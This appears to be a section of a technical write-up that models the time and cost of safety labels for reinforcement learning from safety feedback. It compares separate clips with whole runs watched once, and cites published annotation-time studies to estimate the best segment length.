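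### A simple model of labelling time

Suppose a separate clip costs a fixed a seconds, for working out what is going on and answering, plus b seconds for each step viewed. A run of T steps makes T/k clips of k steps, so labelling all of it takes

$$\frac{aT}{k}+bT\ \text{ seconds}.$$

Alternatively, the labeller watches the run once, as in the protocol for RLSF, and then spends c seconds judging each part. The total is then cT/k + bT. The illustrative figures below assume a run of 1,000 steps at 20 steps per second, so b = 0.05, with a = 4 and c = 1.

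| Segment length k | Separate clips | Run watched once, then judged in parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,050 s | 1,050 s |
| 10 | 450 s | 150 s |
| 50 | 130 s | 70 s |
| 100 | 90 s | 60 s |
| 1,000 | 54 s | 51 s |

Viewing a run takes 50 seconds at every segment length, so only the total fixed time changes. For separate clips, the fixed time equals the viewing time at k = a/b, which is 80 steps here. Halving the segment length nearly doubles the labelling time when segments are well below 80 steps, but lengthening them saves little when they are well above it. Going from 10 to 100 steps saves 360 seconds per run, while going from 100 to 1,000 saves only 36. Labelling time is therefore a good reason to avoid very short separate clips, but a weak reason to prefer whole runs to 100-step segments.

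Adding context to short clips takes a lot of time if the labeller watches it again for every label. With a viewing window of v steps around each segment, the total time becomes (a + bv)T/k. The delivery robot's restart requires a 41-step window, so single-step labels for a 50-second run would take 6,050 seconds, or about 1 hour and 40 minutes. Watching the run once and then judging every step would take 17.5 minutes, provided the labeller remembers what happened.

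### Measured labelling times

Yoshida, Shibata and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Agnostic Point-Level Supervision for Temporal Action Detection*, timed eight workers as they labelled the actions in three sets of videos. In one part, the workers labelled a single frame every 3, 5, 10 or 30 seconds. Their time grew almost linearly with the number of labels. A straight line fitted to the published averages gives 3.1 to 5.3 seconds per label, depending on the videos, plus 18 to 31 seconds per minute of footage. The time per minute of footage is below 60 seconds, probably because workers could skip footage between the chosen frames.

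These results support a fixed overhead of about 4 seconds, although choosing from a list of actions probably takes longer than answering "safe" or "unsafe". They also suggest that one second per judgement may be too low an estimate for a run the labeller has already watched. If each judgement took 4 seconds there too, watching the run once would save no time over separate clips, and its only advantage would be the context.

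When Yoshida and colleagues' workers checked their labels for clear mistakes, their total time rose by between 36% and 84%.

Extra labels can add little to the total time when the material takes a long time to take in. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent 419 seconds choosing between two long chatbot responses, and 455 seconds, only 9% more, when they also marked individual passages in both. They marked an average of 9.4 passages they disliked, so each mark took less than 4 seconds. A label in the video study took about as long, but the same few seconds are a much smaller share of a task that already takes seven minutes.

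Marking exact boundaries takes longer than giving a yes-or-no label. With *ATLAS* (2026), a tool for labelling robot recordings, people took 18.5 seconds per action to mark where it started and ended. Their boundaries were off by an average of 0.06 seconds, or about one step at 20 steps per second. If violations took as long to mark as actions, the delivery robot's ten scattered violations would take about three minutes, and a single stay in the cycle lane would take 18.5 seconds. Watching the rest of the run would add time, but both totals would be far below the 1,050 seconds for judging every step. Marking time depends on the number of separate violations rather than on k.

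Published labelling times don't transfer well from one project to another. *OnPoint* (2026) cites a study in which trained annotators took 50 seconds to mark one point in each action of a one-minute cooking video, and 300 seconds to mark start and end times. On the same collection of videos, Yoshida and colleagues measured 182 seconds for points and 269 seconds for start and end times. Marking points was therefore six times as fast in one study but only about 1.5 times as fast in the other. Anyone choosing a segment length would do better to time a few of their own labellers at two or three lengths and fit a and b to the results.

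### Runs, labels and hours

Papers on safety feedback often report how many runs the evaluator labelled, but this is a poor measure of the work involved. Chirra and colleagues report about 7,900 runs for Point Goal and 890 for Point Circle, a ninefold difference. But each Point Goal run needed 1,000 labels, one per step, while each Point Circle run needed only one, so the totals were about 7.9 million labels and 890.

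A script gave the feedback. The last column below is an illustrative estimate of how long a person would have taken, assuming they watched each run once and then spent one second per label.

| Task | Runs | Steps per run | Steps per label | Labels | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 1,000 | 1 | 7.9 million | 2,300 |
| Driving past a blocked road | 6,242 | up to 100 | 1 | up to 620,000 | up to 180 |
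| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,113 | 58 |
| Point Circle | 890 | 500 | 500 | 890 | 6 |

Labelling Point Goal would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labelling costs about $36 at the US minimum wage. At that rate, feedback would cost nearly $17,000 for Point Goal and less than $50 for Point Circle.

The number of labels can also be a misleading measure of the evaluator's workload. HalfCheetah needed about 1,900 times fewer labels than Point Goal, but its evaluator would still have to watch more than half as many steps. Almost all of the 58 hours is viewing time.

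Low and colleagues also count labelled runs, and they kept the number at 1,000 when they varied the checkpoint interval of TraCeS. The number of labels therefore fell from 50,000 at 20 steps to 25,000 at 40 steps and 10,000 at 100 steps. Under the table's assumptions, labelling would take 28, 21 and 17 hours respectively. Using a fifth as many labels would save only about 40% of the time, because the labeller still has to watch every run. A person would need less time than these estimates at every interval, because they could stop watching a run after its first "unsafe" label.

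On Ant, TraCeS did about as well with one final label on each of 5,000 runs as with fifty labels on each of 1,000. Using one label per run requires a tenth as many labels but five times as much viewing, and it would take 71 hours instead of 28. It would be faster only if each judgement took more than about 4.4 seconds, which is within the range fitted to Yoshida and colleagues' data.

Counts of labelled runs may not be comparable, even for the same algorithm and task. On HalfCheetah, RLSF used 4,113 labelled runs in Chirra and colleagues' experiments and an average of 4,349 in Low and colleagues' comparison. Chirra and colleagues' runs had one label each, but Low and colleagues labelled every 20 steps, which gave about 217,000 labels. Low and colleagues' count also leaves out RLSF's earlier training on recorded data.

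### When a program does the labelling

If a script can read a simulator's cost function, labels are nearly free. Longer segments don't make them cheaper, because the script still has to check the steps one by one until it either locates a violation or reaches the end of the segment. The same is true of an automatic monitor on a real robot, such as a speed sensor. If checking each step takes a lot of computation, the designer can save money by checking fewer runs, but not by merging the answers into longer labels.

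Whole-run labels can be nearly free for a different reason. Low and colleagues point out that people can label runs after deployment, when failures come to light. If a customer reports that the delivery robot blocked their door, the operator has an "unsafe" label for that run without paying anyone to watch it. Someone would still have to review the recording to find the unsafe steps. A run without complaints may still have been unsafe, because many people who had to walk around the robot won't have reported it.

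A program can also suggest labels for a person to check. In the trials described in *GAZE* (2025), people took 43 minutes to review an hour of video with these suggestions and 60 minutes without them. The saving stayed at around 30% for recordings of up to eight hours. In terms of the model, the suggestions reduced the time per step viewed.

In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) asked 18 volunteers to watch whole videos, divide them into segments and mark each one as normal or abnormal, meaning criminal, accidental or catastrophic. The volunteers took an average of 190 seconds per video on their own and 146 seconds when a program had already proposed segments.

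Both groups' labels matched the majority view about equally well, and Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the suggestions didn't distort people's judgement. This is weak evidence, because half of the people whose labels determined the majority view had seen the suggestions. For safety labels, the danger is that a person trusts a program that consistently misses a hazard.

### How costs change the best length

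For the delivery robot, 69-step segments give the most information per label and single steps the most per step watched. With the cost model, one can instead look for the length that gives the most information per second of the labeller's time. If H(k) is the entropy of a label on k steps, this is the length that maximizes

$$\frac{H(k)}{a+bk},$$

with c in place of a if the labeller watches the run once. The lengths below are illustrative and assume scattered violations on 1% of steps.

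| Situation | Seconds per label | Seconds per step viewed | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script labels every step at almost no cost | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate clips of a slow robot that acts once a second | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| A person watches each run once, then judges its parts | 1 | 0.05 | 21 |
| A person labels separate clips | 4 | 0.05 | 38 |
| A supervisor is watching anyway, so only judgements cost time | 4 | 0 | 69 |

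The best segment length rises as each judgement takes longer relative to viewing. It also rises as the policy becomes safer, but more slowly than it would if only the entropy of a label mattered. When 0.2% of steps are unsafe, a single label is most informative at about 346 steps. Viewing that many steps takes 17 seconds, so the best length for separate clips is only about 90 steps.

These lengths are only a guide, since the calculation assumes that learners use all the information in a label and that labellers never miss a hazard. Choosing a somewhat longer segment to show more context only modestly reduces the information per second, though. For example, 81-step clips give about a fifth less than 38-step clips.
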